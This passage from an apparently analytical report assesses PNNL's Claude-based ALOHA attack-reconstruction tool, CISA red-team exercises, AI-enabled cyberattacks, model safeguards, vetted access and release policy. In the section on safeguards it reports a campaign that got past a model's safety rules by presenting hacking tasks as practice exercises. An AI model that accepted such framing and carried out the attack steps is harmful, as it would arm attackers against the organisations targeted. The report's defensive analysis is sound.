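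In this example, reconstruction becomes 40 times as fast, but the whole process becomes only about 1.58 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup. If a stage takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*) times as fast. Here *p* is 15/40, or 0.375, and *s* is 40. Even instant reconstruction would make the whole process only 1.6 times as fast.

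The gain would be larger at a company that does everything else quickly. If planning, testing and repairs took one day each, the whole process would take about 3.4 days instead of 18, which is more than five times as fast. A water company might gain little, because it may have to wait months for a chance to install a repair at a plant that has to run all the time.

EL, the visual language from Damodaran and Rowe, also saved little time on a first emulation. Running the attack took one person about a week instead of ten people two months, but the whole job became only 7% shorter.

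Much of the time in formal security tests in European finance also goes to stages other than the attack. The European Central Bank's framework for such tests, TIBER-EU, recommended four to six weeks for preparation, five for gathering intelligence, 10 to 12 for the attack and four for closing the test, according to NVISO's *The Big TIBER Encyclopedia* (2024). Even if the attack took no time, a test would still take 13 to 15 weeks. ALOHA couldn't remove the whole attack stage, since building the attack is only part of it.

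Amazon claims to have sped up more of the process. Techzine's *Amazon deploys specialized AI agents against cyber threats* describes an internal system called Autonomous Threat Analysis, in which some AI agents imitate attackers while others test the company's detection rules and look for better ones. Amazon says this cuts the time needed to develop security measures from weeks to a few hours. Like PNNL's estimate, this comes from the tool's developer, but it includes the time taken to improve the rules, whereas PNNL's three hours probably cover only the work of producing a working copy of an attack.

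### Which claim the evidence supports

The evidence best supports the claim of "hours, not weeks" when it covers reconstruction alone. If the test environment and tools are already in place, ALOHA can probably build a running copy of a 100-step attack in a few hours, while an unaided specialist would need at least a week. The Chonnam timings support the estimate for ALOHA, and AISI's estimate supports at least the low end of "weeks" for the specialist.

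The claim of "minutes instead of weeks" may be true of short attacks, since the Chonnam system finished most of its attacks in under half an hour. But a specialist might not need weeks for a 27-step attack, and PNNL's only timed test of a longer attack took three hours. The claim of "defense in hours" has the least support, because PNNL doesn't describe any repair to the plant's defences.

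## Whether faster reconstruction improves defence

Replicating an attack is probably a good way to check a protection against it, and defenders would probably do it more often if it took less time and effort. Truong makes a stronger claim in PNNL's January release: "To really protect against an attack, you need to replicate it." Taken literally, this goes too far, because defenders can stop many attacks without running a copy.

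Truong doesn't spell out the argument, but the case for ALOHA seems to depend on four claims:

1. A written report of an attack doesn't show whether a network's defences would stop it.
2. Running a copy of the attack does show this.
3. A fix that stops the copy will also stop later attackers.
4. The work of building the copy is what holds defenders back.

### What defenders can do without a copy

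An attack report usually describes somebody else's network, so readers have to guess how their own would respond. West and Gologorsky (2026) similarly argue in *Train as you fight* that checklists and response plans aren't enough for government agencies without realistic exercises.

Even professional attackers can misjudge a target's defences. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a 2024 advisory, describes an exercise in which the agency's red team sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people at a critical infrastructure organisation. One recipient ran two malicious programs, but a protection the team hadn't discovered stopped both.

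But defenders often don't need to know how a whole attack would unfold. Once the librarian knows about the sticky note, the sensible response is to throw it away and change the password, and a rehearsal wouldn't change that. Larger organisations can similarly install a patch or require a second proof of identity at login. CISA (2023) describes an exercise in which requiring this second proof kept its red team out of a sensitive business system. The people monitoring the network didn't contribute, because they never noticed the red team, even when it tried to provoke a response.

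In August 2026 CISA published an account of two more exercises, at a US government body and a water utility. CISA found no previously unknown software flaw at either, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The weaknesses were in settings, passwords and permissions, which security teams can inspect directly, usually more quickly and safely than by staging an attack.

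The best reply on ALOHA's behalf is that people make mistakes when they install protections, and running a copy of the attack tests the protection as installed. For example, neither of the organisations in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) had applied a Microsoft access control to accounts that belong to software instead of people. The article explains that applications with broad permissions can then get around the normal access rules. An administrator who had switched the control on for staff could easily think the job was finished. An inspection would reveal the gap only if someone thought to check the software accounts, whereas a copy of an attack that used one would probably get through and expose it.

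Replicating an attack is therefore useful for checking a protection, but defenders shouldn't wait for the replica before installing the protection. If a report describes an attack through a flaw that already has a patch, they should install the patch first and test it afterwards.

### What a replay shows

Anthropic argues that emulating an attack reveals blind spots in detection, and that emulating it again after a change to the defences shows how well the change worked. This is sound as long as testers also run the emulated attack without the change in place. An attack can fail because of a wrong command or a broken connection, which would make a useless change look effective.

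| Result without the fix | Result with the fix | What the testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | Attack fails | The fix probably stops this copy |
| Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | The fix doesn't stop this copy |
| Attack fails | Attack fails | Nothing about the fix |
| Attack fails | Attack succeeds | The test is unreliable |

Even the best result applies only to ALOHA's copy of the attack, and only if ALOHA took the same route both times.

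### Fixes that stop only the copy

A defence can fit one version of an attack too closely. In a 2024 advisory about another red-team exercise, CISA concluded that the organisation's "known-bad" approach, which looks for things already known to be malicious, had made other techniques harder to detect. Similarly, a library rule against using the front-desk account at lunchtime would catch a repeat of the sticky-note attack but miss a stranger who logged in at closing time.

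CISA recommends that defenders look for suspicious behaviour whatever tool the attacker uses, and list what a network should allow instead of everything it should block. Defenders can do both without a reconstruction, and both should work against a wider range of attacks than a rule based on one reconstructed attack.

ALOHA could make this problem better or worse. A team that runs one copy of an attack, writes one rule and stops may end up with narrow protection and too much confidence in it. But if copies can be made quickly, the team can try many variants. If each takes three hours, ALOHA could build and run 56 in a week of continuous work, although somebody would have to study the results.

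The variants would need to differ in ways that matter. Balassone and colleagues' imitations of five hacking groups all began the same way, so 56 variants from one model might include far fewer than 56 distinct attacks. Defenders could set some variants aside while writing a rule, then test the rule on them. A rule that stopped only the variants they had already seen would probably do little against a new attacker.

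### AURORA's test of three detectors

Wang and colleagues provide the best published example of what a large set of generated attacks can reveal. They found that researchers usually test intrusion detection systems on a few collections of recorded attacks, many of them out of date. These recordings also can't be rerun to test a live defence. The team therefore tested three research detectors, NoDoze, ProvDetector and Flash, on 250 attacks from its own system, AURORA.

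All three detectors turn records of a computer's activity into a graph that connects items such as programs and files, and look for unusual patterns in it. In the library attack, the graph might link the front-desk login to the program that opened the shared folder, and that program to the calendar. Wang and colleagues simulated five hours of ordinary use so the detectors could learn what was normal. They then ran the attacks, labelled the items involved, and measured how much of the malicious activity each detector found and how often it flagged harmless activity.

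ProvDetector found about 48% of the malicious activity, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 60%. ProvDetector and NoDoze both found significantly more than Flash, and the difference between the two of them could have been chance. Flash made far fewer mistakes about harmless activity:

| Detector | False positive rate | False alarms per 10,000 harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| NoDoze | 2.35% | 235 |
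| ProvDetector | 1.72% | 172 |
| Flash | 0.06% | 6 |

The last column, calculated by simple multiplication, shows why a higher detection rate isn't always better. Someone has to investigate the false alarms, so a small team might reasonably choose Flash even though it misses more.

Wang and colleagues report that performance was significantly worse than on the older datasets, but they don't print the older scores beside their own, so the size of the drop is unclear. They suggest two main reasons. AURORA's attacks are longer, they say, which causes problems for two of the detectors. Flash analyses only items within two links of each other in the graph, so it can fail to follow a long attack. ProvDetector examines a fixed number of the rarest paths through the graph, and a long attack can leave traces on more paths than that. They also suggest that many of AURORA's steps look like normal work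 because they use legitimate tools already on the computer. This is a particular problem for NoDoze, which relies on how often events occur.

These explanations are plausible, but the team didn't test them, for example by letting ProvDetector examine more paths. Five hours of simulated use may also have been too little for the detectors to learn what was normal. Since AURORA's attacks often differ a lot from the reports they are based on, the results are better evidence of how the detectors handle unfamiliar attacks than of whether they would catch the specific attacks in those reports.

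The experiment still supports an important part of PNNL's case, because the generated attacks exposed weaknesses that older datasets had apparently hidden. But Wang and colleagues didn't improve the detectors and then rerun the attacks, so they didn't show that finding the weaknesses led to a better defence.

### Two organisations under similar attacks

*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the red team in CISA's August 2026 exercises got into both organisations, but only the water utility noticed. CISA ran the exercises at the same time and used similar methods.

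The government body's security software raised alerts, but its staff also had thousands of false alarms to deal with, some rated more serious than the alerts the red team had caused. According to Paganini, when the staff finally looked at some of the real alerts, they couldn't work out who owned the affected system or what it did, so they marked the activity as a false alarm. The organisation had several monitoring teams with different tools and no shared view of the network, and no written procedure for passing on a concern. The red team knew it hadn't been caught because it was reading the monitoring staff's email.

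Three employees at the utility clicked on malicious links. The monitoring staff disconnected the employees' computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, which ended the red team's access.

An ALOHA test might have missed the government body's main problem. In an offline copy of its network, the attack would probably have triggered the same alerts, and the testers could have counted them as successful detections. PNNL's offline environment makes testing safer, but it wouldn't have included the thousands of other alarms or the confusion about who should respond. A company could partly make up for this by mixing the alerts from a replay with a normal day's alarms and asking its staff to find the attack.

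In *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), an analyst at WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, attributes the utility's better performance to its staff's knowledge of normal activity and their authority to act quickly, rather than to a larger budget. CISA's own advice to both sectors is much the same. But two organisations are too few to show how much each factor contributed, and their networks also differed.

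The utility's defences also had serious gaps. CISA wanted to continue the exercise, so the utility's IT staff gave the red team access to a computer inside the network. From there, the team took control of the network and gained access to every employee's email. It found passwords stored in plain text, and some accounts had no second login check. The staff stopped the team again when it reached a computer on the way to the industrial controls.

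If the exercise had ended when the staff disconnected the three computers, the utility might have learned only that its staff responded quickly. This is a good argument for ALOHA, because defenders could start an easily made copy of an attack at several points and see what would happen if an attacker got past a strong first defence.

### Known weaknesses that stay open

An organisation may already know about a weakness and not fix it. In the exercise with the 13 phishing emails, the red team later got in through a web server with a known flaw. The organisation's security staff had already found and reported the flaw, but CISA says the organisation's leaders gave it a low priority because they misjudged how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do.

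A reconstruction might have helped persuade the leadership, since a working attack that reaches sensitive systems is harder to ignore than an item on a list. But the repair still might not have been quick. After CISA formally reported the flaw, the defenders took the affected website off the public internet but left the server connected. They declared an incident a week later, after working out that the red team had used the server to enter the internal network.

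The red team got into that server through a hidden program that, according to CISA, an earlier security assessment had left behind. Testing can therefore create weaknesses. ALOHA's offline environment should reduce this risk, provided that nobody copies files from the test machines to the real network.

In these exercises, CISA's red teams had already supplied realistic attacks, and the organisations still had trouble noticing them, deciding who should act or fixing weaknesses they already knew about. Reconstructing an attack wasn't their main obstacle, though it may well be for a specialist team that tests defences every week and can get repairs approved quickly.

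### The uses PNNL proposes

PNNL has demonstrated that ALOHA can rebuild and run a long attack. The evidence for its other proposed uses is much thinner.

| Use | Status | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding and running an attack | Demonstrated | The water plant test |
| Repeating the attack after changing the defences | Described as part of the tool | No results from a changed defence |
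| Suggesting defences | Included in the latest version, according to Truong | No examples or tests |
| Generating detection rules | Possible with a team's own defensive tools, according to Truong | No examples or tests |
| Emulation by small organisations | Intended | No reported trial |
| Wider sharing of reconstructed attacks | Hoped for | No reported example |
| Checking software patches | Planned | None |

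No one has published a before-and-after measure of detection or damage for ALOHA, so it is unknown whether the tool has made any network safer. PNNL could produce such a measure on its model water plant by recording how long defenders take to notice an attack and how much water overflows, then repeating the test after they have used ALOHA to improve the defences. A second group of defenders who spent the same time without ALOHA would show how much of the improvement came from the tool. CISA published its 2-, 10- and 20-minute response times without naming the utility, so secrecy needn't prevent PNNL from publishing similar figures.

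Willis told SIGNAL Media that a user could feed the whole Conti playbook into ALOHA, which would then develop a countermeasure for every attack in it, but gave no example. A good countermeasure has to stop the attack and let ordinary work continue. Deleting the library's shared folders, for example, would protect them from attack but also prevent anyone from using them. Any test of ALOHA's suggestions should include normal activity, and PNNL hasn't described such a test.

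Truong told IT Brew that ALOHA could be useful to any team, especially small ones, and Willis said it would let a single IT person carry out adversary emulation. Protiviti's Justin Turner thought it could also help manufacturers and energy companies, because it could tailor an emulated attack to their networks and control systems.

Small organisations may have the most to gain from ALOHA, since few can afford a red team, but they may also find it hardest to use the results. Where there is only one IT person, that person would have to set up a test network, check the reconstructed attack, interpret the results and make the repairs, probably on top of their usual work. PNNL is working on making ALOHA easier to use, which would help with only some of these tasks. An organisation that still keeps passwords in readable text would probably benefit more from spending an afternoon finding and removing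 them than from spending it on ALOHA.

If reconstructions were easier to make, companies would have less reason to keep them secret, but also less need to share them, because each could build its own from the same report. Companies might then benefit most from sharing a careful check of the reconstruction against the report and a record of which defences stopped it. They may also keep reconstructions secret because they are embarrassed about the attack or fear giving criminals a working copy.

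CISA's August 2026 advisory is a partial alternative. It maps each of the red team's techniques to ATT&CK and compares how well the two unnamed organisations detected the stages of the attack. Defenders could start their own reconstruction from such an advisory, and AURORA already builds attacks from CISA's reports.

So far ALOHA has reconstructed attacks on computer networks. Truong and Willis now want to apply it to individual programs, to test whether a patch removes a flaw. According to Axios, this work builds on findings from a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held at DEF CON.

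ALOHA would start with a "proof of vulnerability", evidence that a flaw exists, such as an input that makes a program crash. It would turn this into a working demonstration of how an attacker could use the flaw, and run the demonstration against the patched software. Willis said the team might also have ALOHA write the patch.

Truong wants to know whether a patch works and whether attackers can get around it. Replaying the attack can test the first fairly well, provided the attack succeeds on the unpatched software. The second is harder to test because failing to find a way around the patch doesn't prove that none exists. ALOHA's tendency to try another route after a failure would help here. If ALOHA also wrote the patch, however, someone should test it with a different model, because Claude might overlook the same weakness both times.

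## Who can use the tool and who might misuse it

PNNL has not released ALOHA, and no public account describes anyone outside the laboratory running it. Deciding who else should have it is difficult because it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. IT Brew reports that ALOHA could also help hackers, and that PNNL's team has to consider how to prevent malicious use.

### One attack, two uses

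A working copy of the sticky-note attack would contain the same commands whether the librarian ran it on a spare computer or a thief ran it on the library's real one. The two uses differ in who gave permission and whose machines are at risk, which no one can tell from the commands alone.

ALOHA would appeal to criminals mainly because it turns a published description of an attack into a working attack. Defenders publish attack reports so that others can protect themselves. A criminal who wants to repeat an attack from such a report faces much the same slow process as a defender, and ALOHA would save both of them weeks of work.

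In its current form, ALOHA would be awkward to use in a real attack. Caldera doesn't break into computers, and antivirus software blocks its standard programs, so someone who stole the tool would still have to get into the target's network and stay hidden. They would also need access to Claude, which Anthropic can cut off. These obstacles would probably stop a beginner but not a professional.

### Which side gains more

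Defenders have three advantages over attackers. They know their own systems, so they can build an accurate copy of the network and choose the attacks that matter to it. They can test legally and openly, with help from suppliers. They can also change something and rerun an attack, while an attacker who fails on a real network may alert the people watching it.

Attackers, unlike defenders, need only one success and nobody's approval. Suppose an automated attack has a 1% chance of working against any one organisation. Against 500 organisations, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. If automation lets the attacker try 5,000 organisations in the same time, the expected number of victims rises from 5 to 50, even though the chance of success against each one is still 1%.

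Faster tools also save attackers a larger share of their work than defenders. A defender who reconstructs an attack in three hours may still have to wait weeks for permission to install a fix, a step that attackers don't have.

The "one success" argument is weaker once the attacker is inside a network. A long attack has many steps, and the defenders need to notice only one of them, provided they respond quickly. The water utility in CISA's exercises did this when it disconnected three computers within 20 minutes.

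Defenders are no longer the only ones who benefit from repeated testing. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes a criminal test laboratory that investigators uncovered in June 2026. Its AI agents followed a process similar to ALOHA's: they looked for new techniques in published security research, matched them to known frameworks, tried them in test environments and reported the results. The laboratory's purpose was to find malicious software that security products would miss.

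Even so, the criminals were testing against products that anyone can buy. They couldn't rehearse an attack on a particular company's network without first learning how it was set up. Whether a tool like ALOHA helps defenders more than attackers therefore probably depends on how quickly the defenders can repair weaknesses.

### What attackers have done with AI

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers mapped each account's activity to the ATT&CK framework and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user appeared to pose, how much Claude contributed and the actual or possible harm.

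Of the 832 users, about 69% had asked Claude for help developing attack tools, mostly malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Most of these attackers were therefore using AI to prepare for attacks, and relatively few were using it for the later steps, which ALOHA is built to run.

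The share of users at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of this rise may reflect better detection. The sample also leaves out banned accounts with too little detail to classify, and attackers Anthropic never caught.

The highest score, 100, went to a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. According to Axios, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations. The hackers used 30 ATT&CK techniques, no more than some low-risk users did. Guru and colleagues attribute the danger to the campaign's scaffold, which let Claude link the stages of an attack and act on the results with little human help. PNNL built a scaffold for ALOHA that does much the same thing for defenders.

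A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the report's cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and had AI rework its tools whenever security products detected them. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software company. Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they don't represent typical misuse.

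Water systems have been among the targets. Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) summarises the security company Dragos's findings about an attack on a utility near Monterrey between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos examined 350 items left by the attackers, and the vast majority were malicious scripts that AI had written. The attackers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

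In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes it as part of a wider move from simple prompts to systems of several agents. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the operators spoke Russian and that the stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Their system studied newly released software patches, worked out which flaws the patches fixed and attacked through those flaws. It used material published to help defenders to build an attack, as a criminal might do with ALOHA and an attack report.

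Google also found attackers using freely available AI tools against a US aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. DiMolfetta (2026) adds in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks.

These systems have weaknesses. Google's researchers said the systems left conspicuous traces because they favoured speed over stealth. After the PHP programming language received two urgent patches in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most didn't work and were probably AI-generated.

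By the end of November the problem was widespread enough for CISA to publish a guide to defending against "agentic offensive frameworks", which are scaffolds for attackers. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA believes the frameworks exploit the same flaws with the same techniques as before, only faster and against more organisations. Established protections therefore still matter, as experts also argued in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026).

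If CISA is right, reconstructions of older attacks remain useful because attackers still use those techniques. ALOHA might also simulate an AI-run attack more realistically than a human red team could, because it acts at a similar speed. Even the water utility's quick response in CISA's exercise might be too slow against an automated attacker.

### When safeguards block defenders

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests and add filters that block others. Safeguards that stop attackers may also stop defenders from testing their own systems. Truong told IT Brew that models might someday reject prompts for attacks even for approved tests. Researchers would then have to work with the models' suppliers or write better specifications.

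Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked dual-use cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Much of the work ALOHA uses a model for is dual-use, so such safeguards have become a practical problem for the tool.

Better specifications can solve only part of the problem, because a model usually can't check a claim of permission. Otto reports that Italy's cybersecurity agency found a campaign whose software got around a model's safety rules by telling it to treat hacking tasks as practice exercises. PNNL could truthfully tell Claude the same thing, and Claude would have trouble distinguishing the true claim from the false one by the text alone.

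If the model refuses a step halfway through a reconstruction, ALOHA might treat the refusal as an ordinary failed step and substitute a milder one that the model will carry out. A log of substitutions should therefore record refusals separately from technical faults.

PNNL and Anthropic don't say whether Claude refused any step of the water plant test. Newer models might refuse more. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic's most capable models now have real-time filters that block prohibited activity, such as ransomware development and mass data theft. Truong and Willis used ransomware as their example when they explained ALOHA to SIGNAL Media.

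### Access for vetted users

To limit misuse, Anthropic checks the user as well as the request. Its Cyber Verification Program lets approved security teams use Claude with fewer restrictions for work on systems they have permission to protect. Guru and colleagues say the company sends higher-risk dual-use work through this programme.

As of late 2026, Anthropic's current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

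| Model | Who can use it | Treatment of risky cyber work |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | The public | Safeguards block or limit it |
| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Approved teams can do more of it |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | The public | Approved teams can apply for more advanced capabilities |

Price would be a minor obstacle for a team like PNNL's. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the Chonnam study's ratio of input to output tokens, ALOHA's million-token test would cost about $72, or perhaps several times that. Either amount is small compared with a specialist's wages.

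Data retention could matter more. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, although some verified customers who already have an exemption can keep that exemption for now. A reconstruction may include a network's layout and a list of attacks that work against it, and some utilities would hesitate to leave that information with an outside company for a month.

Vetting also takes effort, and it suits organisations that can easily show who they are and what they protect. A national laboratory should manage this, but the lone IT worker whom Willis wants to help may find it harder. Vetting can't rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen account. OpenAI has specialised cyber models too. ThreatBeat (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May to help find and patch flaws in critical systems.

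Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities through security products. Users of these products give Mythos a defined task and receive only a specified result, such as a suggested patch. They cannot ask the model for an attack. The company argues that this is much safer than direct access.

ALOHA doesn't fit that design easily, because its main product is a running attack. PNNL could keep the attack on its own servers or in a sealed test environment and give the customer only a report on which steps the defences stopped. This would suit small organisations, because someone else would handle the model and its safeguards. But they would have to trust PNNL with a copy of their network, and outsiders still couldn't inspect the tool.

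PNNL has not said which model ALOHA uses now or whether the team has applied for verified access. Both public demonstrations used Sonnet 4, which came out before verified access existed.

### Whether to release the code

Truong told SIGNAL Media that the team would like to make ALOHA open source, so that anyone could read, use and change its code. In the same interview, Willis was reluctant to say that this would happen, though it remained a possibility.

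The laboratory's commercialisation office has to take ALOHA through an approval process, which includes showing that it is safe and secure enough for release. Truong said this takes a long time and that permission sometimes never comes. SIGNAL Media also mentions a federal policy that agencies should release at least 20% of their new custom-written code each year. That target applies to an agency's code as a whole, so it doesn't require anyone to publish ALOHA, and an agency is unlikely to choose an attack tool first.

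The best argument for releasing ALOHA is that criminals already have similar tools. Several of the frameworks that CISA warns about are free, so keeping ALOHA private hurts small organisations much more than attackers. Publication would also let independent researchers check PNNL's claims about speed and fidelity.

Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that the frameworks are free but that criminals are still working out how to run them. On Russian-language forums, some ask for tutors or offer to work for nothing to learn. ALOHA's main selling point is that it needs little expertise, and Truong's "click and go" would appeal to these people too.

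Open-source code is hard to withdraw once people have copied it, and PNNL couldn't ensure that everyone used it with Claude. According to Gray, criminals are already looking for models without safeguards to power such tools. Anthropic's filters and account bans wouldn't stop a version of ALOHA that ran on one of those models.

PNNL could take a middle course between full release and secrecy by licensing ALOHA to vetted organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos, or by publishing its test results and keeping the code private. Publishing the results would answer many of the open questions about the tool at little risk. Licensing would give more defenders access to the tool, and PNNL could revoke the licence of any customer who misused it.

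The team told SIGNAL Media that it was integrating the technology into other products, but did not name the products or any prospective partner. PNNL does not appear to have announced a release, a licence or a commercial partner since then.

### Relying on one supplier

ALOHA depends on Anthropic, whose technology President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using on 27 February 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic had agreed to supply Claude to the Department of Energy, with a dedicated engineering team to help build agents for the department's laboratories (EnergyNow, 2025). PNNL announced ALOHA a few weeks after that agreement.

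The dispute was about Anthropic's contract with the Department of Defense and was unrelated to ALOHA. Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

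The order soon affected PNNL's parent department, the Department of Energy. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an official statement from early March that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Those uses presumably included ALOHA.

The timeline below follows the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

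| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Agencies start to remove it, some with six months to finish |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California grants a preliminary injunction | The order is on hold |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic switches both models off for all customers |
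| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions | Anthropic restores the models |
| 27 August | The same judge rules mainly for Anthropic | Hegseth's instruction to contractors and one risk designation are void |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rejects Anthropic's other case | The Pentagon's second risk designation stands |

In August Judge Rita Lin called the broad measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless". FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that Lin found the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, failed to give it proper notice and disregarded required procedures. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers argument and its claims against some agencies that had taken no action or only temporary measures.

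The September decision lets the Department of Defense remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. It matters less for PNNL, which belongs to the Department of Energy, but it could still limit ALOHA's market because a military base that wanted the tool might need a version without Claude. This was the legal position in mid-October, and court action could have changed it by December.

The Department of Energy seems to have stayed keen on Claude. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the department's top IT official said "everybody wants" it. Wilkinson, in *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*, also names Anthropic among the suppliers that the department's employees favour. These remarks are about the department's general AI services and don't show what its laboratories did with their research projects.

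SIGNAL Media reported in an undated article that the team "is already working with Anthropic". The article cites PNNL's release of 8 January and was online by 21 May, so the interview took place between those dates and could have been before or after the order. The article therefore doesn't show that the work continued through the ban.

It is not publicly known whether PNNL paused ALOHA, moved it to another model or carried on as before. The order was in force for about four weeks before the injunction, and the six-month phase-out may have allowed the team to keep working.

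Lin's ruling doesn't remove the underlying risk, because it confirms that the Department of Defense may choose its own AI supplier. Agencies can drop Claude for ordinary reasons, and Anthropic can retire a model or tighten its safeguards. Access can end suddenly, as it did in June, when customers lost Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days because of a dispute that didn't involve most of them.

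PNNL could adapt ALOHA to work with several models. National laboratories already use OpenAI's models, so an alternative should be available. But switching models would probably affect the results. In the Chonnam study, Claude's copies matched the reports much better than Gemini's did, although the software was the same. PNNL would need to repeat its tests with each model before relying on it.

GAO suggests the simpler precaution of keeping a fallback for critical security work, such as rule-based software or a manual procedure, in case an AI system is unavailable. ALOHA already works with a suitable fallback, Caldera. If ALOHA saved each finished attack in a form that Caldera could run alone, defenders who lost access to Claude could still replay those attacks, though they would have to build new ones by hand.
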